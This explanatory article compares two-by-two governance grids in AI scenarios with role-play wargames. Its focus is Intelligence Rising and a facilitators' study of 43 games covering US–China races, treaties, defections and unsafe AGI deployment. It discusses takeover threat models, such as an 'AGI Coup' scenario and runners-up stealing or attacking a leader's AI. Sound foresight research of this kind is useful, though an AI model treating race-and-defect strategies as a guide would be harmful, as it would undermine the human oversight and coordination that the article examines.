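# Role-play simulations as an alternative to fixed governance axes in AI scenarios

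## What is a governance axis, and what does a game put in its place?

A scenario describes one way the future could go. People write scenarios to prepare for several possible futures, and a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Research institutes, companies and governments have written many about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because experts disagree about how quickly the technology will develop and how it will affect economies, armies and states. Nearly all of these scenarios have to address governance, meaning who may build powerful AI systems, who can stop them, and whether rival countries accept common limits.

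An author can settle those matters before the story begins, or can ask a group of people to act for governments and AI companies and record the rules and bargains they arrive at. The second method is an *actor-based simulation*, in which players decide for states, companies or other actors and their interacting choices produce the outcome. One example is Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between the United States, China and the leading AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the game's lessons.

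### Building a grid

A *governance axis* is a variable that describes how AI is governed and whose value a scenario's author sets in advance. One such axis is domestic control, which is how far a state can direct or restrain the AI developers within its borders. Another is great-power relations, which is how far the United States and China cooperate or compete over AI. If each axis has two values, combining them gives a *grid* of four *cells*, and each cell is the starting point for a story.

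| | Hostile US–China relations | Cooperative US–China relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak domestic control** | Companies in both countries race with few limits, and each government treats the other side's progress as a threat. | The two governments agree on common limits but have little power to make their own companies keep to them. |
| **Strong domestic control** | Each government directs its developers closely and turns their work to the contest with the other. | The two governments agree on common limits and can enforce them at home. |

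The author picks the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, gives each two values far enough apart to make different worlds, and writes a story for every cell in the grid. Neighbouring cells differ in only one respect, so a reader can compare the two stories in the top row to see what cooperation changes when governments are weak at home. The method can also use more than two axes. *Advanced AI* by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, started from 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI and finished with five scenarios.

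A simple grid usually rests on four assumptions. One is that each axis can vary independently. All four cells get a story, as though strong government control at home were equally compatible with friendly and hostile relations abroad. But either axis may influence the other. A government that fears a rival may take control of its AI companies for security, or it may leave them alone so that they move faster. In either case, one cell of the hostile column becomes much more plausible than the other.

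The grid also holds each value constant for the whole story, so cooperation that exists in the first year still exists in the tenth. A scenario in which a treaty collapses halfway through doesn't fit in any single cell, because it starts in one and ends in another.

A fixed governance axis also gives every country the same value, such as "strong domestic control", so it leaves no cell for a world where the Chinese government can control its AI developers but the US government cannot.

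The author also sets each axis's value from outside the story. Relations are hostile because the author chose that column, and the characters react to governance they had no part in creating.

An author could fix some of this by adding axes, but the number of scenarios grows quickly. If the United States and China have separate values for domestic control, there are three two-valued variables and 2³ = 8 cells. If each variable can also change halfway through the story, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, and with four periods there are 2¹² = 4,096. That is too many to write, so fixing governance at the start is a reasonable simplification.

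### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) use a larger grid in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They consider what happens if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI capable of any intellectual task that humans can perform. The first axis is how centralised development is, with either one actor leading or several racing closely. The second is the resulting shift in world power: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The grid gives eight scenarios, with names such as "Cold War 2" (several developers, and America's adversaries gain) and "The AGI Coup" (one developer, and both sides lose power). They tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews with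 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose futures for their impact rather than their probability.

Neither axis is purely a governance axis. Centralisation depends partly on policy, such as export controls on advanced chips, and partly on how much computing power AGI turns out to need. The power shift is an outcome, and an author who fixes the outcome has to invent governance that leads to it. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies takes the lead, the United States works with its allies to restrict access to chips and data, European regulators settle on a joint approach with their American counterparts, and China and Russia struggle to keep up. Washington and Brussels agree in this story because the chosen ending requires it, whether or not they would in reality.

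Pavel and colleagues list the key assumptions behind each story and acknowledge that the two axes are "not fully independent". Geopolitical decisions and the centralisation of development affect each other, and cheaper training could make it harder for any one country to dominate. They address this by discussing the interaction within each scenario. That helps a careful reader, but every cell still gets a story, however implausible the interaction makes it.

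### What the designers of a game fix

A game also starts with decisions by its designers. They choose the actors, perhaps two presidents and two company heads. They give each actor goals, and resources such as money, researchers or computing power. They decide which moves the players may make, the year in which play opens and how much time each turn covers. Anything they fix about the world or an actor before play begins is a *starting condition*.

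Role-play simulations leave governance for the players to determine. Suppose that a group plays out the example above. The American president proposes binding limits on the country's AI companies. A company head objects that a Chinese competitor will overtake them within a year, so the president asks Beijing for a matching limit. Beijing agrees in public but continues a secret project. When the project is discovered, the American limits collapse as well. No cell in the grid describes this sequence of events. Both variables changed value, each partly because of the other, and the Chinese state had firm control of its developers when the American state lost control of its own.

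A game gives up the grid's guaranteed coverage. A grid's author writes a story for each of its four corners, but a *run*, one complete play of a game by one group of players, produces a single path, and fifty runs may all end up in the same corner. The other corners might be empty because of how the world works, or only because of the players and the rules.

Much of the vocabulary for such games comes from the military. A *wargame* is a simulation of a conflict or competition in which the decisions of opposing human players influence events. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace the form to late eighteenth-century Prussia and note that designers have since extended it from troop movements to diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. A *tabletop exercise* is a lighter format in which participants play by discussion, usually for a few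 hours and with few rules. The labels overlap in practice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise and also discuss its limitations as a wargame.

The *facilitator* is the person who leads a run. In the AGI exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*, also from RAND, the facilitator plays the US National Security Advisor and guides the participants through a crisis. Often the facilitator also handles *adjudication*, which means deciding the results of the players' actions by judgement, rules, dice or a mixture. If a player announces a secret research project, somebody has to decide whether it succeeds and whether the other side's spies notice. Every such ruling depends on a view of how the world works. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in the early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising depended heavily on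 the facilitator's "world model". Governance in a game therefore comes from the players' choices and from somebody's opinion of what those choices would cause.

### Scenarios and games at RAND

Both methods owe a good deal to RAND in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Air Force funded its work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist there, with pioneering scenario analysis. In Kahn's scenarios, an analyst reasoned through a chain of events on paper. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell later made scenario planning famous in business when it used the method to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. The school of planning associated with Shell, "intuitive logics", derives from Kahn's work and uses the two-by-two grid as a standard tool.

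The two games, both called "Cold War Game", are slightly older. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs them from RAND's archives.

RAND's mathematicians designed the first game, which was highly formal. Over two weeks the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a rudimentary economy of five commodities, and made economic, political and military moves under fixed rules. A table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack. In one case the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. The designers hoped to develop the game until it could test real strategies, so its results had to be repeatable. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, therefore wanted to use expert judgement only while building the model. During play a human was to act as "something like an analogue computer", taking in stimuli and giving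 out decisions.

RAND's social scientists had no part in this design and rejected it as unrealistic because it left out culture, psychology and emotion, which they thought decisive in international politics. They also argued that the mathematicians' model still relied on judgement, hidden in the choice and measurement of its variables. The same objection applies to a governance axis, since someone has to decide what counts as "strong" control and whether strong and weak are the values worth comparing.

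Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues in the social science division answered with a game of their own, which Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*. Its players represented the top executives of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western European countries. Goldhamer and Speier noted that every player had spent time in the country whose government they played. Players submitted each move in writing, with a date, and referees ruled on whether it was feasible given the legal limits on that government and the weapons it actually had. The game had no table of outcomes for feasible moves. Referees could also leak all or part of a secret move to the other side, or pass on a false version.

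The Soviet and European teams had to act as they judged their governments would, while the American team could try any strategy it thought best, free of domestic political constraints. A separate group played "Nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, the deaths of important people and new technologies. The referee could return to an earlier move and start a new sequence from a different choice, much like an author moving from one cell of a grid to the next, except that the players still decided what followed.

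This realism took a lot of work. The division played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and the last run took up nearly all the working time of 13 people for a month, including three senior foreign service officers. Kahn, who pioneered the written scenario, was one of the consultants on that run. Goldhamer intended the game to be slow, not a quick test of strategies, because he expected the most fruitful results to come from arguing about the moves.

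The two games ended very differently. In one run of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by using hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of a synthetic Middle East then occupied both countries. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game, and players who had called for bold policies in their publications acted cautiously. Emery argues that realism made the second group take their decisions more seriously. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their rules, players and secrecy, and each was run only a handful of times. Emery acknowledges that it is unclear why the mathematicians were so ready to use the bomb. It is safer to conclude only that two games designed at the same institution to study the same conflict can give opposite results.

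Goldhamer and Speier listed three payoffs from political gaming: education, trying out a strategy before real events test it, and finding problems for further research. The format soon spread to universities and the State Department, although Bloomfield admitted in *Political Gaming* (1959) that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games. By the time of Jones's *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), RAND treated the free-form game as a general way to examine certain problems, most often political-military ones.

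The disagreement between the two divisions continued after their games ended. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) sets out the complaints against each type of game: nobody can replicate a free-form game, and rigid rules normally keep players from exploring any branch that the designers did not build in. As a compromise, it proposes a one-person computer game with partly rigid rules. Designers of AI games face the same choice about governance. Listing the available treaties in the rules makes runs easier to compare, but it stops players from inventing another kind of treaty.

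### When a game is suitable

Since a game costs more people and more time than a written scenario, it needs a problem that justifies them. Avin and colleagues take their criteria from two earlier writers. The first is the policy scholar Edward Parson, who held that role-play suits problems with high stakes that are too complex for standard decision procedures. Parson gave three conditions:

1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
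2. The choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

From J. Scott Armstrong, a researcher on forecasting, Avin and colleagues add two more:

4. People expect large changes.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

Parson's conditions rest on the idea that many agents with many options create more possible paths than one expert can think through. Armstrong's fourth condition separates role-play from ordinary extrapolation, because when only small changes are likely, a forecaster can work from current trends or past cases. Avin and colleagues argue that conflict between players pushes them towards ideas that nobody would have had in calm discussion, including the improbable but serious cases that a game is supposed to turn up. These arguments concern where a game should help and don't establish how accurate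 its results will be.

AI governance clearly meets the first condition, since an American limit on AI development may not last if China or the companies refuse to go along with it. It also seems to meet the second, since players in the early runs of Intelligence Rising tried breaking up technology companies, luring researchers from one country to another and interfering with the supply of specialised hardware, and an author with two axes would have struggled to list all of these actions in advance. Anyone who expects AI to transform economies and armies within a few years or decades will think it meets the third and fourth.

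The cooperative column of the example grid can still meet the fifth condition, because conflict here means a clash of aims, and two governments on good terms can want different things from a treaty. Each may see an advantage in *defection*, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while counting on the others to keep it. The condition excludes problems with a single decision-maker. If the two countries have a settled treaty and the only open question is how one regulator should schedule its inspections, a written analysis will answer it with much less effort than a game.

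## How does Intelligence Rising turn players' choices into governance?

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as a role-play about a future with advanced AI. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, acted it out with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The exercise "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. Over the next two years, Avin developed the game with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

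### From free-form exercise to policy tree

In the early version, players could choose almost any role, including presidents, armies, health ministries, robotics companies, advocacy groups and the United Nations. A run had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players announced whatever actions they liked and the facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with a random number generator. Avin and colleagues wanted realistic play that still left room for surprises, so they gave players a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the real actor would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

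In one of these runs, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but a universal basic income kept most people content. Someone had built AGI, and informed sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. After each run, the facilitator revealed what had happened in secret and invited the players to dispute the rulings.

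The free-form game produced so many different stories that its designers struggled to find patterns in them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players in this game who could neither carry out advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome.

A larger group therefore built a structured game at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. It had four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. The European Union and the United Nations no longer had players.

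The designers held a second workshop in February 2020 and moved the game to Google Slides and Discord when the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. They began testing the online version in April. This version introduced formal conditions for winning and losing, a simpler path of technological progress and a set of social harms that result from AI products.

In-person play resumed in 2022, and a new charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game from its nine original collaborators. Its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) counts about 50 games by April 2024. By then the charity had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, and had standardised the game materials to make the workshops more consistent. Free-form play remains an option, and CSER lists free-form versions for large groups and for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

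In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research into how to govern the most capable AI models. Until then, players had to think up every policy themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, excluding any that used the policy tree. The rules described below are from those 43 games.

The teams have since changed with the industry. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a company team could be OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a larger group could add Google or another company. A full game took four to five hours. A three-hour version also existed, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten the game didn't work, and that online players tended to lose interest or answer their emails. The charity was still growing, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY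 STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* lists its income for the year to April 2025 as about £306,500.

### What the teams have and what they want

Each team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' introductory slides for players, explains their uses. Soft power shapes public opinion, attracts talent and helps pass laws. Hard power is military force. Teams use cyber power to hack others or defend themselves, and can spend their budget on raising the other three scores or hiring researchers.

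A separate resource, "talent", measures a team's capacity for AI research, including its people, data and computing power. Computing power became so contentious in play that the designers later gave it its own mechanism at a participant's request.

Teams use talent to advance along a *technology tree*, a chart in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. The online version has four levels and two lanes, one for AI that handles language and builds models of the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the first level, a team might develop a general language model, which gives it one extra unit of talent. Turning that research into a text-completion product adds one to the team's budget, and turning it into automated propaganda adds one to its soft power.

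Research at the fourth level leads to radically transformative AI, the game's most advanced technology, with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. It takes the form of either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

The tree also contains safety technologies. They require talent from the same pool, so a company can't use any unit it assigns to safety in the race to the next level.

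New products can create *concerns*, the game's term for harmful side effects such as misinformation. Governments and companies can spend actions to address them. If nobody does, the global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls. Hostile acts between the United States and China also reduce it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate or plan early. A government that does nothing therefore ends up with weak domestic control.

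A team wins by developing radically transformative AI safely, or by raising one of its four main scores to 3 points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if any team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

These conditions affect the value of a treaty. An agreement to stop advanced AI research blocks only one of the two routes to victory, so China could keep to it and still win through cyber power. No team wins simply because the treaty holds. A treaty helps a team by making the shared loss less likely or by holding back a rival, and either benefit may seem small to a team close to winning.

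### One turn of the game

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. Most games have four to six turns.

The turn opens with negotiation. Each team meets at its "headquarters" to agree on a strategy, then talks to the other teams. A president might offer a company money in exchange for military research, or two governments might draft a treaty. The players alone decide what to offer and whether to offer it sincerely.

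Each team then chooses two open-ended policy actions. A government may propose a law, a blockade, a research institute or anything else its players can think of. The rules allow only two actions to represent the limited attention of real leaders. A US president who uses one to help win re-election and the other to respond to a crisis over Taiwan has none left for regulating AI.

Each team must also allocate all of its talent, which makes it harder to agree on a pause. A company can't tell its researchers to stop work, so to slow down it has to move them to safety technologies or to products based on existing research. The new products may then create more concerns for the governments to deal with.

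For each decision, the team chooses whether to act publicly or in secret. At least one of its two policy actions must be public, but it may hide the other and its research. The facilitator resolves secret moves privately, but rivals may find out through hacking or ordinary spying if they use an action on it and succeed.

Every team commits to its choices before learning what the others chose. Neither government can therefore wait to see whether the other keeps a promise before deciding whether to keep its own.

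The facilitator then resolves everything at once, usually with six-sided dice. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success. In the structured game of 2019, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

That gives 33 per cent with one die, 56 per cent with two and 80 per cent with four. Extra talent helps, but each additional die adds less than the one before. Policy actions leave more to the facilitator, who judges how feasible an unusual plan is given the team's powers and budget, and what would happen if it succeeded.

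The turn ends with a world update, in which the facilitator describes how the world has changed, adjusts the scores and tells individual teams the results of their secret moves. The next round of negotiation starts from this updated world, so a law passed in one turn becomes part of the situation the players face in the next.

### Takeovers, elections, treaties and the final roll

Four rules deal with governance more directly.

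Nationalisation is the strongest form of domestic control in the game, and a partnership between the government and a company is a milder alternative. When the Chinese government tries to take over Tencent, it generally succeeds, and the two can then act as one. The US government faces extra checks. The facilitator may require a roll for internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest between the government's soft power and the company's, which represents a challenge in court. The players decide whether to attempt control, but the designers and the facilitator have made it harder to achieve in the US than in China. Facilitators also handled takeovers slightly differently, so the same attempt might have succeeded under one and failed under another.

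The US team also faces a presidential election every two turns, or every four years in the game, while the Chinese team has no equivalent. A die roll decides the winner, but the facilitator takes into account circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If the presidency changes hands, the same players have to act for the new president, who may not care about a treaty they negotiated under the previous one. The players decide how sharply policy changes.

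When parties agree on a treaty, the facilitator may apply an optional rule called the *defection check*, secretly asking each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, judging by how much effort the parties have put into verification. For example, a treaty with inspectors and monitored data centres is harder to break than a joint statement. The question may also suggest cheating to a player who hadn't considered it.

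The last rule applies when a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI. In almost every game, the facilitator offers that team the chance to delay because of safety concerns. If the team goes ahead, a die roll determines whether the system is safe. Facilitators varied in how they judged the degree of safety. Companies approaching this point often hurried to research the safety technologies they had skipped. Even if every party has kept to a treaty and waited for strong evidence of safety, the facilitator typically still rolls a die before telling the end of the story.

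When several teams deploy systems in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system makes the overall outcome unsafe. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, one joint project has an 80 per cent chance of a safe outcome, two separate projects have a 64 per cent chance (0.8²), and four have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). With the same standard of safety research, a world with one shared project is about twice as likely to survive as one with four competitors. Players are therefore better off under the rules if they merge their projects, provided they can trust each other long enough to do it.

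### An invented example: a treaty and a secret breach

This example is invented, including its scores, dice and rulings. It begins in turn three with global stability at 5. Alphabet has four units of talent and is ready to start fourth-level research. Any roll needs one success.

| Turn | What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The United States and China agree that nobody will start fourth-level research. Alphabet and Tencent endorse the treaty. | The players |
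| 3 | The US team spends one action on the treaty and one on inspectors. China signs in public and secretly orders a hack of Alphabet to check on it. | The players, within the rule of two actions |
| 3 | No team deals with rising unemployment, a concern created by AI office software. Global stability falls to 4. | A rule, after the players' neglect |
| 3 | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply. Only Alphabet chooses to cheat. | The players, under the optional defection rule |
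| 3 | The inspectors can enter only registered data centres, so Alphabet gets two dice to hide its project. It rolls a 5 and a 2, and they find nothing. | The facilitator sets the number of dice, and the dice decide |
| 3 | Alphabet puts all four units of talent into the forbidden research. One die shows a 6, and the project succeeds. | A player's choice, then the dice |
| 3 | China gets three dice for its hack and rolls one success. The facilitator privately tells the Chinese team about the project. | The facilitator sets the number of dice, and the dice decide |
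| 4 | China publishes the evidence. The US president tries to nationalise Alphabet but fails the roll for support in Congress. | The players, then a rule and the dice |
| 4 | An election is due. The facilitator lowers the president's chances because of the scandal, and the president loses. The US players, now acting for the successor, give up the takeover. | A rule, the facilitator and a die, then the players |
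| 5 | Alphabet has an AGI ready. The facilitator offers a delay for more safety work, but Alphabet deploys it. | A player |
| 5 | Two safety technologies are missing, so the facilitator puts the chance of safety at 60 per cent. The roll fails and all four teams lose. | The facilitator and a die, then the rule of shared loss |

The treaty failed because one company chose to break it, but the players' choices in turn three could have led to several other situations. Three rolls followed from those choices. Alphabet had a 5/9 chance of hiding its project from the inspectors and a 65/81 chance of completing the research, and China had a 19/27 chance of discovering it. The probability that all three succeed is

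5/9 × 65/81 × 19/27 ≈ 31 per cent

There is about a 13 per cent chance that the hack fails and the other two rolls succeed. In that case, turn four opens with a treaty that looks sound. Both governments believe they control their companies and can trust each other. China has no evidence to publish, the US president has no reason to attempt a takeover, and Alphabet is a step closer to AGI than anyone else knows.

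The facilitator's rulings also affect the outcome. If the facilitator had thought the inspectors more capable and given Alphabet one die to hide the project, the probability of the sequence in the table would have fallen from 31 to 19 per cent, even with every player making the same decisions. Another facilitator might have reasoned that a company as large as Alphabet could hide a project almost anywhere, and given it four dice.

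## Which governance combinations appeared in 43 games?

Patterns that recur across many runs of Intelligence Rising are better evidence of how governance usually develops than a single run, which one die roll or one ruling by the facilitator may have decided. The main source for these patterns is the study of 43 games, which covers almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues released it as a preprint in October 2024 and published it in *Futures* in 2025, with the same main findings.

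### How the facilitators reconstructed the games

The evidence consists mainly of what three facilitators remembered. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. These numbers add up to more than 43 because ten games were run by two or all three of them together. In the other 33, only one of the three saw what happened.

After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form recording the key events at four stages of play and ranking eleven themes, such as agreements between states, military threats and competition for researchers. The facilitators completed the form for 17 games, or 40 per cent. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client.

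Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated any of the games, led a *structured elicitation*, a procedure for drawing out people's knowledge in fixed steps. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then worked alone to list answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitator's views. The three facilitators then met, put every answer on a virtual note and sorted the notes into groups. The recurring storylines formed 12 groups, including espionage, races between companies, elections and the difficulty of cooperation.

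The facilitators worked alone at first, which kept them from echoing each other in the meeting. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the reflections are not independent. The facilitators may also remember dramatic games better, since a nuclear war in the last ten minutes is easier to recall than an agreement on data protection.

"Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" mostly describes frequency in words such as "often", "few" and "quite a few", and does not count the games that produced a treaty, a nationalisation or a safe outcome. The forms could have supported a tally for 17 games, but no tally was published. Readers can therefore learn that defection was common in the few games with a treaty, but not whether it occurred in three out of four or six out of ten.

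### Control at home

The US and Chinese governments usually ended up with different degrees of control over their companies. In China, the government and its company, either Tencent or Baidu, effectively acted as one team. Their players spent most turns planning moves together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The company tended to do what the government asked, so the state controlled it in practice well before any formal takeover.

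The US government players spent the early turns trying to persuade the American companies to join forces or agree on a strategy, and the companies often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. Companies sometimes refused to develop them, but in quite a few games they agreed in exchange for government resources, and many times they did the research in secret.

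American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. They spent a lot of time telling both governments how important AI safety was, but assigned most of their researchers to building more capable systems. Audits might have exposed this, but players rarely made them a priority. The companies grew so large that their research capacity and available cash matched or exceeded what the government could devote to AI.

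Formal ties between governments and companies became closer as the games went on. Midway through a game, players often created joint organisations, such as an industry collaboration on safety or a public-private partnership to develop more capable AI. Towards the end, governments often tried to nationalise companies or partner with them. Full nationalisation was more common in China, while the US government usually settled for a partnership. It very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives federal agencies powers over companies when national security is at stake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the companies avoided this because they had gained so much soft power and wealth by then.

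These partnerships are hard to place on an axis of domestic control. The government had a formal role and supplied military protection, which suggests strong control, but the American company often kept the most important choice, the final decision on deploying radically transformative AI. In the study's discussion of races between states, "nationalisation" includes both partnerships and complete takeovers. Direct competition between states occurred in "a large minority" of games and often required nationalisation in this broad sense, so some of those governments may have had much less control than the word suggests.

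Ordinary regulation tended to come late. Government players mostly responded to harms from existing products and struggled to invent policies that would still be useful a few turns later. Some worked on misinformation or data governance while companies automated jobs on a large scale or approached radically transformative AI. In one typical decline, global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms and hostile acts between the United States and China.

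In some games, a government took strong measures on AI safety in the first turns, then moved on to other goals. The facilitators suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way, and might return to the issue only after a serious accident.

Players often resisted one extreme form of weak control, a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to dominate everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that players may have judged correctly that markets would prevent this, or may have had trouble imagining something so unfamiliar. They also point out that the East India Company held comparable power in the 1700s.

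### Races, treaties and attacks

How the two countries competed depended partly on how involved their governments were at home. When governments gave companies broad freedom, the companies raced each other. In most games, governments competed through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, the governments competed directly.

When both governments stayed largely out of AI development, American companies had a better chance of reaching radically transformative AI first. But they often neglected safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. Weak control in one country therefore made relations with the other more hostile, an interaction that a grid with two independent axes leaves out.

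Few games had an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, and in those that did, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement. In an example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

Governments often didn't negotiate until somebody was close to radically transformative AI. The facilitators saw this more when they thought players were portraying the American and Chinese leaders realistically. With little time left, the two sides usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Defections often followed hurried agreements, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict.

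American elections could also undo an agreement. The US team sometimes used its actions in the turn before an election only to improve its party's chances. If a Republican then replaced a Democrat, the new president usually abandoned much of the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. The size of this effect depended on how the players portrayed the new president. AI was the deciding election issue in only a few games, near the end, so a vote mostly about other issues could change AI policy.

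Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the race in the game was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the same was happening in reality. He added that safety could sometimes remain a priority if a government treated it as part of national security. The Chinese team, which faced no elections, was generally more predictable.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. For example, China and Tencent might discover Alphabet's project and launch a joint cyber operation to halt or steal it. One bloc often led in cyber power while the other led in research, which gave the runner-up a good chance of stealing the leader's work. Companies and governments could pool their defences, but an attack could still succeed on a die roll.

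A theft in the final turn sometimes led to further attacks and sometimes to negotiations between the two blocs. In other games nobody responded, so both blocs deployed their systems and rolled for safety.

Military attacks had worse results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that armed conflict never improved a game's outcome, and that players used nuclear weapons in a few games. War could destroy data centres, reduce the number of researchers and end safety research, while giving the survivors a reason to deploy AI quickly. Building up military strength was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because rivals could see it.

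The study gives few proportions, but it reports that in around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly for computing power and seized the factories of the chip manufacturer TSMC. This set American companies back considerably, and China gained if it could restart production. Even so, events in Taiwan rarely decided the result, because disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it.

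The facilitators frequently saw the leader's careful safety efforts fail at the end of the game because the runner-up started a conflict. The runner-up's players feared that a rival with radically transformative AI would permanently impose its values on everyone, and a safe system would let the rival do that just as well as an unsafe one.

After this experience, the facilitators came to see a treaty guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical for a future in which one AI system dominates. Unlike a promise to slow down, such a treaty restricts what the winner may do after the race. But once China or the United States has the dominant system, the other side may have no means of enforcing it.

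Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that developers would have to build the guarantee into the AI systems themselves, and rivals would need to inspect the work to confirm it. That requires two governments to open their most sensitive national security projects to each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such cooperation unprecedented and say researchers have paid too little attention to how these agreements might work.

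### What came before good outcomes

Games more often ended well when the states coordinated, whether by sharing research findings, working together on safety or adopting regulations that applied to everyone. Outcomes also tended to be better when players paused development before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, because they had time to check that the technology was safe. The facilitators concede that this much caution is "perhaps less realistic".

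The most promising combination was nationalisation with an international agreement. Nationalisation brought each country's companies under one decision-maker, and the agreement reduced the pressure to race other countries. Only a few games had both. Even then, a party could cheat in secret, and if others found out, the agreement could collapse and a conflict could start.

Strong control in one country also seemed to help with safety. Players in the Chinese government tended to prioritise it, and in the games where China won the race, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. The facilitators attribute much of China's success to how easily it could nationalise its companies. But this advantage did not reassure the American side, so the danger of a last-minute attack remained.

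In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes only from the middle of the game. This often helped, but many games with a champion still ended badly. The champion might have been sincere or only trying to gain soft power, and its effect depended on whether the other teams would coordinate.

Without counts, it is impossible to tell how much coordination improved a group's chances. For example, if five of the 43 games had lasting coordination and four of them ended well, their success rate would be 80 per cent. If 30 of the other 38 games also ended well, their rate would be 79 per cent, and coordination would have made almost no difference. The facilitators' accounts suggest a much larger gap. The facilitators also say that good futures "almost always" required coordination, but the rules made this likely by letting one unsafe system ruin the outcome for everyone.

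The clearest finding from the games is that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost all of them. Many of the players knew about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the same game. Faulty memory is less likely to have distorted this finding than a claim about what happened "often", because a team that gave up its lead at the last moment would have stood out. It would still help to know how many teams faced the choice and how dangerous each believed its system to be.

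This result is compatible with the finding that pauses helped, because the helpful pauses came earlier, before anyone had radically transformative AI. More than one team often reached it in the same turn, so a team that waited to deploy might have let its rivals go first.

### The patterns on the grid

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not sort their games by domestic control and great-power relations, so the placements below are interpretive. The middle column follows their descriptions of frequency.

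| Pattern | How often it occurred | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments leave their companies to race | Not stated | Weak control, hostile relations |
| Governments race through the companies they support | Most games | **No single cell:** relations are hostile, but China has more control than the United States |
| Governments compete directly, often after nationalisation or a partnership | A large minority of games | Strong control, hostile relations, if the state really directs the company |
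| The Chinese company works with its government while US companies deceive theirs | Typical of the two countries, with no count | **No single cell:** control is strong in China and weak in the United States |
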